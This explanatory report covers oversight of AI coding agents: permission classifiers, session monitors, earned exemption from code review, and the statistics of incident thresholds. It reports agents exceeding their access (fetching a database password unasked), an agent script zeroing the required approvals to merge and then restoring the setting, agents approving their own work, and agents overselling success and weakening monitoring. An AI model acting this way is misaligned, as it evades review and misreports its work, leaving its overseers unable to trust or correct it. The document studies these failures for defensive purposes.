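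A company could compare the two modes by randomly assigning developers to each and counting serious incidents, but these are so rare that the trial would have to be very large. Planting harmless test prompts in developers' normal sessions would take far fewer people, and would also show whether developers read more carefully when the code is their own.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. A company can do this without turning off auto mode by writing a rule that requires a person's approval for certain commands, such as deploying a new release, and leaving everything else to the classifier. The developer then gets a few prompts a week about decisions that matter, and is much more likely to read them. This setup is close to what supporters of human sign-off want for critical systems.

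### When the request is vague

The classifier does far worse when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81.0% of all unsafe actions, and the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it. The researchers don't consider this result comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

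Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of support tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well. This counts as out of scope in the test because the user may delete only their own files.

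In the original runs, the checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They were about as likely to block a permitted action as a forbidden one. Yang and colleagues then had the checkers judge the recorded actions again, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the limits, such as which user's files the agent could delete.

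| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate on the same 24 out-of-scope actions was 54% in the original runs, 67% here, and 42% in a third check. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there are so few actions and the classifier can give different results each time. The improvement from stating the limits is far too large for this variation to explain.

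Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. When Yang and colleagues replaced the checkers' models with stronger ones, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions. Claude Code missed only one, but the stronger model had refused every request in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked many more harmless actions in a separate test.

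Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. A person with the same information might have approved many of them, so the high miss rates partly measure how unclear the requests were. But developers do write unclear requests. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include actions that followed vague instructions to clean up branches and cancel a job.

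Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action. However, these limits came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct, and an ordinary user will forget some. Even so, adding "only my files, and only in the test environment" to a request takes a few seconds and probably helps more than choosing a better checker.

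In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review blocked 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, according to Trębacz and colleagues, whereas Yang and colleagues found that a later version missed about nine in ten. OpenAI's cases covered actions such as weakening security or transferring data where the user hadn't intended it. Those actions are suspicious whoever asks for them, while deleting a file is suspicious only if the file belongs to someone else. A company therefore can't assume that a vendor's miss rate will apply to its own work. It would do better to collect some of its developers' real requests, decide which actions each one permits, and test the checker on those.

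### OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions

Auto mode and Auto-review decide whether a single action can run. OpenAI also has a second model examine its employees' coding sessions as a whole, a system described in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026). The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model. It received everything the agent had read and done, including the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI uses to find out what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier, worried that the agent's explanations could mislead it.

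The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and graded what it found by severity. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

If there were 20 million sessions, 1,000 moderate alerts would be one per 20,000 sessions. Reviewing all of them at 15 minutes each would take a person 250 hours. Spending even one minute on every session would take about 170 years of full-time work, so human review at this scale isn't practical without an automated filter.

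Outsiders can't tell from the alert count how safe the agents were, because OpenAI hasn't published a miss rate for the monitor. The company reported that the monitor caught every problem employees had reported, along with some they hadn't. But employees would be most likely to report the obvious cases, so this is a fairly easy test. The 0.1% of traffic that the monitor doesn't cover also matters when alerts are this rare. If it contained 0.1% of the 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000 sessions, or 20 for every moderate alert.

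A review within 30 minutes is also too late to save a database. But it can reveal recurring problems, such as an agent using passwords it was never given, so that engineers can fix the permissions or the model. Dividing the alerts by the number of sessions would give a natural incident rate, though OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts would lead it to require people to approve agents' actions.

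OpenAI changed its approach a few months later. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that employees had been testing a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't revealed. As far as OpenAI has said, no alert count or rate triggered the pause, so the pause was closer to Amazon's decision after its outages than to an automatic threshold.

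Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session while the agent is working. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the agent's work and decides whether it should continue. The monitor can catch a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would approve, which checking one action at a time can miss. The monitor also removes much of the delay in the March system.

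OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, though OpenAI gives no percentages. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary pauses.

A pause gives the user more information than an ordinary permission prompt, since they can inspect the whole session. But OpenAI hasn't reported how often users let a paused session continue, or how often they were right to. If most pauses are false alarms, users may start approving paused sessions by reflex too.

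## The case for letting agents earn exemption from review

An automated checker such as auto mode ignores history, so an agent that has made a thousand good documentation fixes gets the same scrutiny as it did on its first. Supporters of earned exemption want companies to track how each kind of change turns out, and to stop requiring merge review for a kind once its record is long and clean enough. An agent could then merge spelling corrections without human review, while a person would still read every change it made to the payment system.

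An agent's record applies to one kind of work, because agents are better at some kinds than others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five agents opened in public Python projects up to November 2025. Teams generally merged narrow, well-defined changes at higher and steadier rates than changes that required a broad understanding of the project. They also merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's. The two may have been given different tasks, but a company can't assume that one agent's record will hold for another.

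### PagerDuty's fifty groups

PagerDuty sells software that alerts engineers when systems fail. *98.7% adoption was the easy part* (Reddy, 2026) describes an episode that changed how the company thought about autonomy. An engineer was using Claude to set up a database connection, and the first credentials lacked the necessary privileges. The agent fetched the database password without being asked. Nothing bad happened, but the engineer, who had been watching, later asked colleagues what the agent would do when nobody was watching.

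Reddy concludes that autonomous delivery "has to be earned". A repository qualifies for automatic approval only if it has gradual releases, good test coverage and mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to check that the tests detect them. It must also be connected to the company's service mesh, the layer that manages traffic between its services.

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026), published in July, sets out how a kind of work would earn exemption. The company analysed a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months and devised two labels for every change:

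- The work category describes what the change does. There are ten, ordered by their usual risk, from documentation, configuration and dependency updates up to new features and schema migrations (changes to the structure of a database).
- The impact tier, from one to five, describes how far the change reaches and how hard it would be to undo. Tier one is the most serious.

PagerDuty divides agents' pull requests into fifty groups and tracks each group's approval-without-changes rate, which is the share that a person approved without asking for revisions. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval when the company has seen enough examples and the rate stays above the group's threshold. A person reviews everything that no explicit policy covers. PagerDuty has not published the thresholds or the number of examples it would require.

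Fifty groups may be too many for the data. An even spread of 3,000 pull requests would put 60 in each group, but the rarer groups will have far fewer. PagerDuty lets a team apply one rule to several groups, which gives each rule more data but makes the record less specific.

In July, the system labelled real tickets, plans and pull requests only to collect evidence, and it did not make merge decisions. In late August, *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026) confirmed that PagerDuty still did not let agents ship code.

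### Two changes on their way to a merge

PagerDuty would use one classifier before the agent starts work and another after it finishes. The table shows how the system would handle two invented changes if a group needed 100 examples and a rate of 95%.

| Step | Updating a library in an internal reporting tool | Moving customers' on-call schedules to a new database table |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier reads the ticket and the agent's plan | Dependency update, tier five | Schema migration, tier one; flagged for extra oversight before any coding |
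| Second classifier reads the finished change | Same labels | Same labels |
| Group's record | 140 examples, 97% approved without changes | Six examples, five approved without changes |
| Policy | Exempt | No exemption |
| Result | Merges unread | Waits for a person |

The second classifier is needed because a change can turn out riskier than its plan. If the new version of the library forced the agent to rewrite billing code, the finished change should get a more serious tier than the plan did, and a person would read it. Both classifiers are language models and will sometimes be wrong, so PagerDuty compares their labels with people's. Mislabelling is a particular problem here because a risky change could merge unread based on a record of harmless ones.

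### What a clean approval proves

A person may approve a change without revisions because it was excellent or because they barely looked at it. PagerDuty acknowledges that its rate can't distinguish the two. This is worse than ordinary noise because careless reviewing makes exemption easier to earn.

Suppose two teams each use an agent that gets 10% of its changes wrong, and reviewers ask for revisions only when they spot a fault. The first team's reviewers catch 80% of the faults, so they approve 92% of the changes without revision. The second team's reviewers catch 20% and approve 98%. If an agent earns exemption at a 95% approval rate, only the agent with the less careful reviewers qualifies, although the two agents did equally good work.

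Careless approval is common enough to matter. Vercel, a web hosting company, found that people had approved more than half of the pull requests in one of its largest repositories without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, present these figures as a reason to stop requiring review for low-risk changes, but they are an equally good reason to distrust any record built from approvals.

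PagerDuty's answer is to look at other evidence as well. The time a reviewer spent and the depth of their comments give some idea of how carefully they read, and later repairs and incidents show whether the approval was justified. The company says none of these measures is perfect.

Early users are also more likely than typical users to believe in the system, forgive its mistakes and read ambiguous results favourably, so the early record will probably look too good. PagerDuty suggests returning a group to full human review from time to time and comparing the results.

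A record can also go out of date. Suppliers release new models every few months, and PagerDuty's post sets no rule for what happens to an exemption when an agent switches to a new model. Restarting the count each time would be safest, but a rare kind of change might then never qualify for exemption.

### When an agent submits the approval

An approval might not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies this at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds loan-analysis software. Manji, the technical lead, works there with two other engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through a personal GitHub account. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change.

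The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. For each one, Manji checked GitHub's records to see whether another account had approved the exact version that merged, and whether that version had passed the required tests beforehand. Manji then searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions, which went back to 14 September, for the commands that submitted the approvals.

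From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch met the rule, leaving out automatic dependency updates:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The technical lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| Only the technical lead's, through an agent | An engineer's | 71 |

For 71 of the merges (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted. In 57 of those, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub records these 57 as one person checking another's code, although an agent had written at least part of the change and another agent session had submitted the approval.

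Manji decided to approve some of those 71 changes and left the decision on others to the agents, but no record shows which were which. The other 192 merges may not have had a careful human reader either. The transcripts from the engineers' machines were not available, and one engineer said that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, which the engineer then checked.

An approval-without-changes rate based on records like these would be partly circular, because agents would be helping to earn their own exemption. It would also leave out objections attached to approvals. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a fault be fixed, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

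The agents could also change the review rules. On 29 September, a script run by an agent session set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. PagerDuty wants exemptions kept in a policy outside the agent so that people can withdraw them, but that works only if the agent can't edit the policy. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the settings. Bashi AI had not yet made these changes three days after the study ended.

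The study covers one very small company, and the author directed the agents. Still, any team whose agents use a developer's login could have the same gap in its records and would not see it on GitHub.

### When the evidence stops arriving

Once a group is exempt, people stop reviewing its changes and the approval-without-changes rate stops updating. If the agent gets worse the following month, the record will still show the 97% that earned the exemption. The company needs other evidence, and PagerDuty lists several kinds:

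| Evidence | What it can reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Changes bad enough to remove | Teams may repair a fault without removing the change |
| Corrective changes | Faults that the team repaired later | Somebody has to link the repair to the original change |
| Failed deployments and rollbacks | Faults that appear soon after release | One release may contain many changes |
| Incidents | Faults that did serious harm | The harm has already happened |
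| Sampled review | Faults that nobody has run into yet, and poor design | The reader may be careless |

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar system, adds that teams sometimes revert a change only as a precaution. It also warns that when several changes go live close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

In sampled review, a person reads a random share of the changes that merged automatically. It is the only item in the table that can find a fault before it causes trouble, though as of July PagerDuty had only planned it. Suppose an exempt group merges 200 changes a month. At $15 each, reading all of them would cost $3,000 and reading one in ten would cost $300. If 10% of the changes were faulty and readers caught 80% of the faults in the sample, they would find one or two a month. That could be enough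 to prompt a closer look, but such a small sample would not reveal a slight decline in quality.

Someone checking a sample of an agent's changes has even less reason to concentrate than an ordinary reviewer, because the changes have already merged. Anthropic tested people's attention by planting dangerous commands in permission prompts. A company could likewise test these readers by adding a few changes with known faults to the sample.

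### Who withdraws the exemption

PagerDuty leaves this decision to its engineering managers. It believes bad outcomes should inform the policy but not change it automatically. A manager can discount a revert that was only a precaution. A manager may also want to suspend an exemption that is working well when the company can tolerate less risk than usual, such as before a major launch.

The second reason is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out automatic suspension. Managers could keep the power to withdraw an exemption early, while a fixed rule suspended it after a serious incident. If the rule mistakenly suspended the exemption for a group of 200 changes a month, the company would pay for up to $3,000 of unnecessary reviews before a manager restored it. Without the rule, the exemption continues until somebody notices the pattern, and managers have to decide after a bad week, as Amazon's did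 in March.

### How often people read agents' changes

Many changes written by agents already merge with no record that a person read them, and in most cases there is no system for earning that exemption. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular public repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from software, and 16% had some human participation.

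People may have read more than 16% of them, because the study counted silent approvals as no review. But more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, rather than actual review.

In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human authors'. So the lack of recorded review has a lot to do with how these projects treat all code. The main difference was that, among reviewed pull requests, 25% of the human authors' had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the agents'.

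More recent figures are higher. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent pull requests that merged in May and early June, in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Of these, 55.7% had a human reviewer other than the author. The share ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, but the ranking may not mean much because there were fewer than 40 pull requests per agent on average. A developer who read an agent's change and merged it under their own name would not count as a reviewer.

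Neither source covers private code. At the company He and colleagues studied, 68% of all pull requests still had some human review in April 2026.

### Companies that merge changes unread

Vercel requires no human reviewer for low-risk changes to the repository that holds its website, documentation and sign-up pages. Phamous and colleagues report that 58% of pull requests there now merge without one, whether a person or an agent wrote them. A language model labels each pull request high-risk if it changes authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and low-risk if it changes styling, tests, documentation or similar work. Pull requests that change 100 or more files or any file in certain protected folders always go to a person.

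Vercel introduced the system in three steps. It first labelled changes without acting on the labels, then showed the labels to engineers, and finally let low-risk changes merge. Before starting, it decided to end the experiment if more than 5.1% of changes were reverted (three times the usual rate), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team came to oppose it.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with two of the 513 that were reviewed. This is encouraging, but engineers seem to have chosen which changes to send for review, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about. 70% of these voluntary reviews contained no comments, so the comparison is largely between changes that skipped review and changes that were reviewed lightly.

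The stopping rule for reverts was very loose for changes this safe. If low-risk changes normally fail about 0.4% of the time, their failure rate could have risen tenfold without reaching the limit. The model also marks only 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could merge without a person reading them unless they touch a protected folder.

Exemption may have improved the remaining reviews. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers could also see the model's warnings by then, which may account for some of the increase. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had marked as high-risk and a person had approved.

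*AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system at Intercom, a customer-service software company. Several agents check each pull request for different problems, such as code that doesn't match its description, and the system does not approve large changes. It approves just over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. None of the more than 100 pull requests in the pilot were reverted, and another 497 were merged in the first four weeks of wider use.

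Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, and credits its automated approval for part of the difference. But agents are involved in over 93% of its pull requests, so even if every automatically approved change were an agent's, people would still have approved about four fifths of the agents' work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often engineers revert automatically approved changes. The few changes that people still write by hand may also be unusually difficult.

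Meta's system, RADAR, comes closest to the idea of earning exemption. Meta has an agent that works from runbooks, which are preset prompts for one type of change, such as removing unused code. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook's changes can merge unread only if its record over the past 60 days shows:

- no production incidents
- few reverts
- few rejections by human reviewers
- a minimum number of merged changes

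Each change must then pass a model's review and get a low enough score from a program that predicts the risk of an incident. Some parts of Meta let runbooks with a strong record merge the safest 50% of changes by this score, while other runbooks can merge only the safest 20%. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day, and delays each merge so that a person can still reject it.

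Because the 60-day record must be free of incidents, a runbook should automatically lose its exemption after an incident. Rejection counts are less useful once a runbook is exempt, because fewer people read its changes and rejections will fall even if the work gets worse.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes at Meta and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that gap must come from choosing safe changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes, by the program's score, include 60% of those that cause incidents. The changes in that 10% would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them.

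The published rates combine agents' changes with human-written ones, which can also go through RADAR. The paper doesn't give separate failure rates for the periods before and after Meta relaxed the risk limit, so the rates don't show whether relaxing it was safe. The paper also claims a 330% reduction in the time to finish a change, which is impossible because no time can fall by more than 100%. But experts examined the incidents and, as far as the paper's wording makes clear, concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, which is better evidence for the exemptions than the low incident rate.

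### Exemption without a record

A company can also exempt changes by judgement alone. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* normally requires a second person to review a change, but makes an exception for low-risk work, such as documentation, configuration and typo fixes, if an AI has reviewed it. According to Willison, the Claude Code team at Anthropic still has people review critical changes, but relies more and more on automated review for the product's outer layers.

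Benjamin Stark explains that at the software company Ona, an agent can approve a low-risk change, but a person always clicks the merge button. This leaves a clear record of who accepted the change, although that person could click without reading it.

Tools for automatic approval are now easy to get. GitHub's Copilot became able to approve pull requests in September (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). Anthropic's Claude Ship, released in beta in November, applies a team's own approval policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). A team can therefore switch on exemptions in an afternoon, whereas PagerDuty had spent months collecting evidence and still wasn't ready.

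### Rare failures and lost practice

A good record mostly shows how an agent does on ordinary changes. Bird, an engineer at PagerDuty, predicts that AI review will be "better on average and worse in the tail", meaning it will miss fewer everyday faults but more of the rare, serious ones. A group could merge hundreds of changes without trouble before a serious fault appeared. Impact tiers help by limiting exemption to changes that would do little damage and be easy to undo, so the tier may matter more than the approval rate.

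Engineers also learn about a system by reading changes to it. Bird worries that they will have to repair code at night that they have never seen, and that they will be less practised because agents will have handled the easy problems. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off at Meta is favourable for now, since RADAR's changes are unlike the ones people usually review, but that it could shift as automation spreads. At Vercel, some teams still review low-risk changes to share knowledge. Sampled review would also help, because engineers would read some of the code they may later have to repair.

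## How to set an incident threshold, and when a review is worth its cost

Sign-off after incidents, automated checks that call in a person, and earned exemption all require a company to judge whether an agent has become too risky, often from a handful of incidents. Few companies publish the thresholds they use. Claude Code's block limit and Vercel's limit on reverts are exceptions, while PagerDuty hasn't released its thresholds. Most of the numbers below are therefore for an imaginary company whose agents merge 500 changes a week.

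### Incidents per action, session or merged change

Suppose this company's agents move on to longer tasks in July:

| | June | July | Incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 8 | – |
| Actions | 100,000 | 200,000 | Unchanged |
| Sessions | 2,000 | 2,000 | Doubled |
| Merged changes | 2,000 | 3,000 | Up by a third |

A manager could use these figures to argue that the agents are as safe as before, somewhat less safe, or twice as dangerous. The best denominator depends on which check the company is considering. Merge review happens once per change, so its threshold should use incidents per merged change. A threshold for action approval should use incidents per action, leaving out actions that only read or search files.

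Even a low rate per session can add up to many incidents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, the imaginary company would have 38 cases a month.

If a threshold counts incidents without accounting for the number of changes, agents can cross it just by doing more work. Agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Unless the total number of pull requests fell, agents opened more than twice as many in September as in March. Suppose one change in 500 causes an incident, and a company requires review after three incidents in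 a week. The company would reach that limit in 8% of weeks if agents made 500 changes a week, and in 58% of weeks if they made 1,500, even though each change was just as safe.

He and colleagues faced the same problem when they counted bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were busier in general. After the researchers allowed for this, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

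A more direct test is to link each fix to the change it repaired. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) did this for public projects and found that the odds of a merged change later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's in the same repositories. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. This suggests that an agent's change is somewhat riskier than a person's, but the agents may have had different work to do, and most fixes repair something much less serious than an incident.

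### How long a clean record has to be

An agent with no incidents may be safe, or it may have been lucky. If each change has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance that *n* changes in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

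*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

An agent therefore needs about 3,000 clean changes, or six weeks' work at the imaginary company, to show that its incident rate is below 1 in 1,000. Real records are often shorter. None of Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes were reverted, but their true revert rate could still be as high as 0.45%. That is above the 0.39% revert rate for reviewed changes, so the record doesn't establish that skipping review was safer. If one of PagerDuty's fifty groups had 60 changes, all clean, its true incident rate could still be as high as 5%.

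An agent that causes one incident can still pass if the test is extended. With one incident in *n* changes, the upper limit on its incident rate is about 4.7/*n*, so it would need about 4,700 changes instead of 3,000. But extending the test whenever an agent fails makes the test more lenient. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at 3,000 changes, but a 7.6% chance overall if the company lets it continue to 4,700 after a single incident.

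The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A company that took 5% as the rate for the group of 60 would spend far too much on reviewing it. A better estimate also uses experience with similar work. If that experience amounts to *a* incidents in *b* changes, and the new record has *x* incidents in *n* changes, then

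estimated rate = (*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *n*)

With one incident in 1,000 similar changes, the estimate for the group of 60 is 1/1,060, or 0.09%. The upper limit helps in deciding whether a record is long enough for exemption from review, while calculating costs requires the estimate.

### False alarms and missed changes in a weekly trigger

Suppose the company tolerates incidents in 0.2% of changes, so it expects one a week. It wants to require full review if the rate rises, but incidents will sometimes cluster by chance. If they are independent and average *m* a week, the chance of exactly *k* in a week is given by the Poisson formula:

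*e*<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!

Adding up the chances for every count at or above a limit gives the share of weeks in which the company would require review:

| Incidents in a week that trigger full review | False alarms: share of weeks at the tolerated rate | Detection: share of weeks at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 8% | 58% |
| Four or more | 1.9% | 35% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 18% |

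If the company set the alarm threshold at three incidents a week, it would have a false alarm about every 12 weeks. Raising the threshold to five would reduce that to about one every five years, but a tripled incident rate would then go undetected for more than five weeks on average, during which the agents would cause about 16 incidents. The standard method for counts of this kind sets a limit at the average plus three times its square root, and raises an alarm only when the count exceeds that limit. With an average of one incident a week, the limit is four, so the alarm is raised at five or more.

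Rare incidents provide too little information for a weekly limit to detect a rise in the incident rate both quickly and reliably. A larger volume of changes helps. With 1,000 changes a week, a limit of six incidents would give false alarms in 1.7% of weeks and detect a tripled rate in 55%.

Incidents also aren't always independent. If an outdated wiki page causes an agent to make the same mistake three times in a day, the company has only one problem to fix. It could count the three incidents as one toward the threshold and still record the damage from each.

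### Pooling weeks with a cumulative-sum chart

A weekly limit ignores earlier weeks. Three incidents a week for three weeks would never reach a limit of four, although the company would have had nine incidents when it expected three. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess forward. Each week, the company updates a score:

new score = old score + this week's incidents − 2

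If the result is negative, the score resets to zero. The 2 is halfway between the one incident a week the company tolerates and the three it wants to detect. The company requires full review when the score reaches a limit.

With a limit of three, weekly counts of 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 give scores of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Review therefore starts after the fifth week, even though no week had more than three incidents. The table compares CUSUM with the weekly limits, assuming that the score starts at zero:

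| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubled rate | Average time to detect a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more in a week | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Four or more in a week | 53 weeks | 7 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Five or more in a week | 273 weeks | 19 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of three | 152 weeks | 9 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of four | 538 weeks | 14 weeks | 4.4 weeks |

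CUSUM with a limit of four is modestly better than the five-a-week rule in every column, but it still takes months to detect a doubled incident rate.

The company can adjust the chart for volume by subtracting 0.4% of the week's changes instead of a fixed 2. In a week with 1,000 changes, it would subtract 4, so extra work alone wouldn't raise the score.

Once full review starts, reviewers will catch some harmful changes before they merge, so there will be fewer harmful incidents even if the agent has not improved. To decide when to stop reviewing, the company should therefore count the harmful changes that reviewers caught as well as those they missed.

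### Incidents that nobody records

All these calculations depend on the company detecting incidents. If it detects only a share *d* of them, the upper limit after *n* apparently clean changes is 3/(*nd*). A company that detects half would need 6,000 apparently clean changes instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Detection can also take time, so the count for the latest week will usually be incomplete. The faulty payment retries in the earlier example were discovered after 11 days.

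If better monitoring raises the share of incidents a company detects from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate doubles although the agents are no worse. A company that counts near misses from its reviews will record fewer of them if the reviews become less careful. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same happened in repositories without agents, so agents probably weren't the cause. Most of the agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review, so reviewers could have logged only a few of the faults in them as near misses.

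Agents can also hide problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of "overselling success" in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. These include declaring an incomplete task done and concealing an ongoing error. A company that fills its incident log from agents' own reports will miss these cases.

A company can estimate how many incidents it is missing by searching for them in two separate ways. Suppose engineers on call record 20 incidents in a quarter, and an audit of the same period finds 15, of which the engineers had also recorded 10. The engineers recorded two-thirds of the incidents the audit found. If they recorded two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 30, and both searches missed five. The true number is probably higher, because obvious incidents are likely to turn up in both searches and subtle ones in neither.

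### Severity, and harms where one case is enough

A threshold can account for severity by giving each incident points and limiting the total, but that total will be very erratic.

Suppose minor incidents score 1 point and happen once a week on average, while severe incidents score 100 and happen once in 100 weeks. The average is 2 points a week, with a standard deviation of about 10. In nearly every week, all the points come from minor incidents, but a week with a severe incident totals at least 100. A limit of 50 would in practice require review after any severe incident, a rule the company could write directly. A limit of 5 would also trigger a review when enough minor incidents happened in one week, but a simple count of incidents would do that at least as well.

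People also disagree about severity. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), two experienced developers graded faults in code from 1 to 3. Their agreement was only 0.315, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, although one chose 1 and the other 3 in only 5% of cases. Using fewer grades may improve agreement. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), agreement between a model's severity labels for bugs and people's was 0.64 with four grades and 0.90 after the researchers merged them into two.

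A company could therefore grade incidents as minor or severe, track the minor ones on a CUSUM chart, and require action after a single severe one. Severe incidents should include irreversible harms, such as leaking customer data or deleting records that have no backup. They should also include near misses, because only luck or another safeguard prevented the harm.

Severe incidents are too rare for a measured rate to determine when people must review changes, and an error budget doesn't help because it counts only downtime. Suppose a company accepts at most one severe incident per 100,000 changes. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 changes without a severe incident to show with 95% confidence that an agent meets that limit. At 500 changes a week, that would take more than 11 years. Even an agent exactly at the accepted rate would have a 23% chance of causing a severe incident in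 its first year. One incident is therefore weak evidence that the rate is too high, but waiting for a second could mean another irreversible loss.

OpenAI's decision in July to pause its long-running model was closer to this kind of rule than to a limit on the incident rate. After a severe incident, fixing the permissions or the model may help more than adding merge review.

### When the model changes

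Restarting an agent's record with each new model is practical only for common kinds of change. The imaginary company can collect 3,000 changes in six weeks, but a PagerDuty group with 60 changes every six months would need 25 years to collect that many.

A company can keep the old record but give it less weight. Suppose it has seen one incident in 4,000 changes with the old model. It could count that record at a tenth of its weight, as 0.1 incidents in 400 changes. The estimated rate starts at 0.025% either way, but new results change it more when the old record has less weight. If the new model causes an incident in its first 100 changes, the estimate rises to 0.22% with the reduced weight and only 0.05% with the full weight. How much to reduce the weight is a judgement, and if the new model works very differently, it may be better to ignore the old record.

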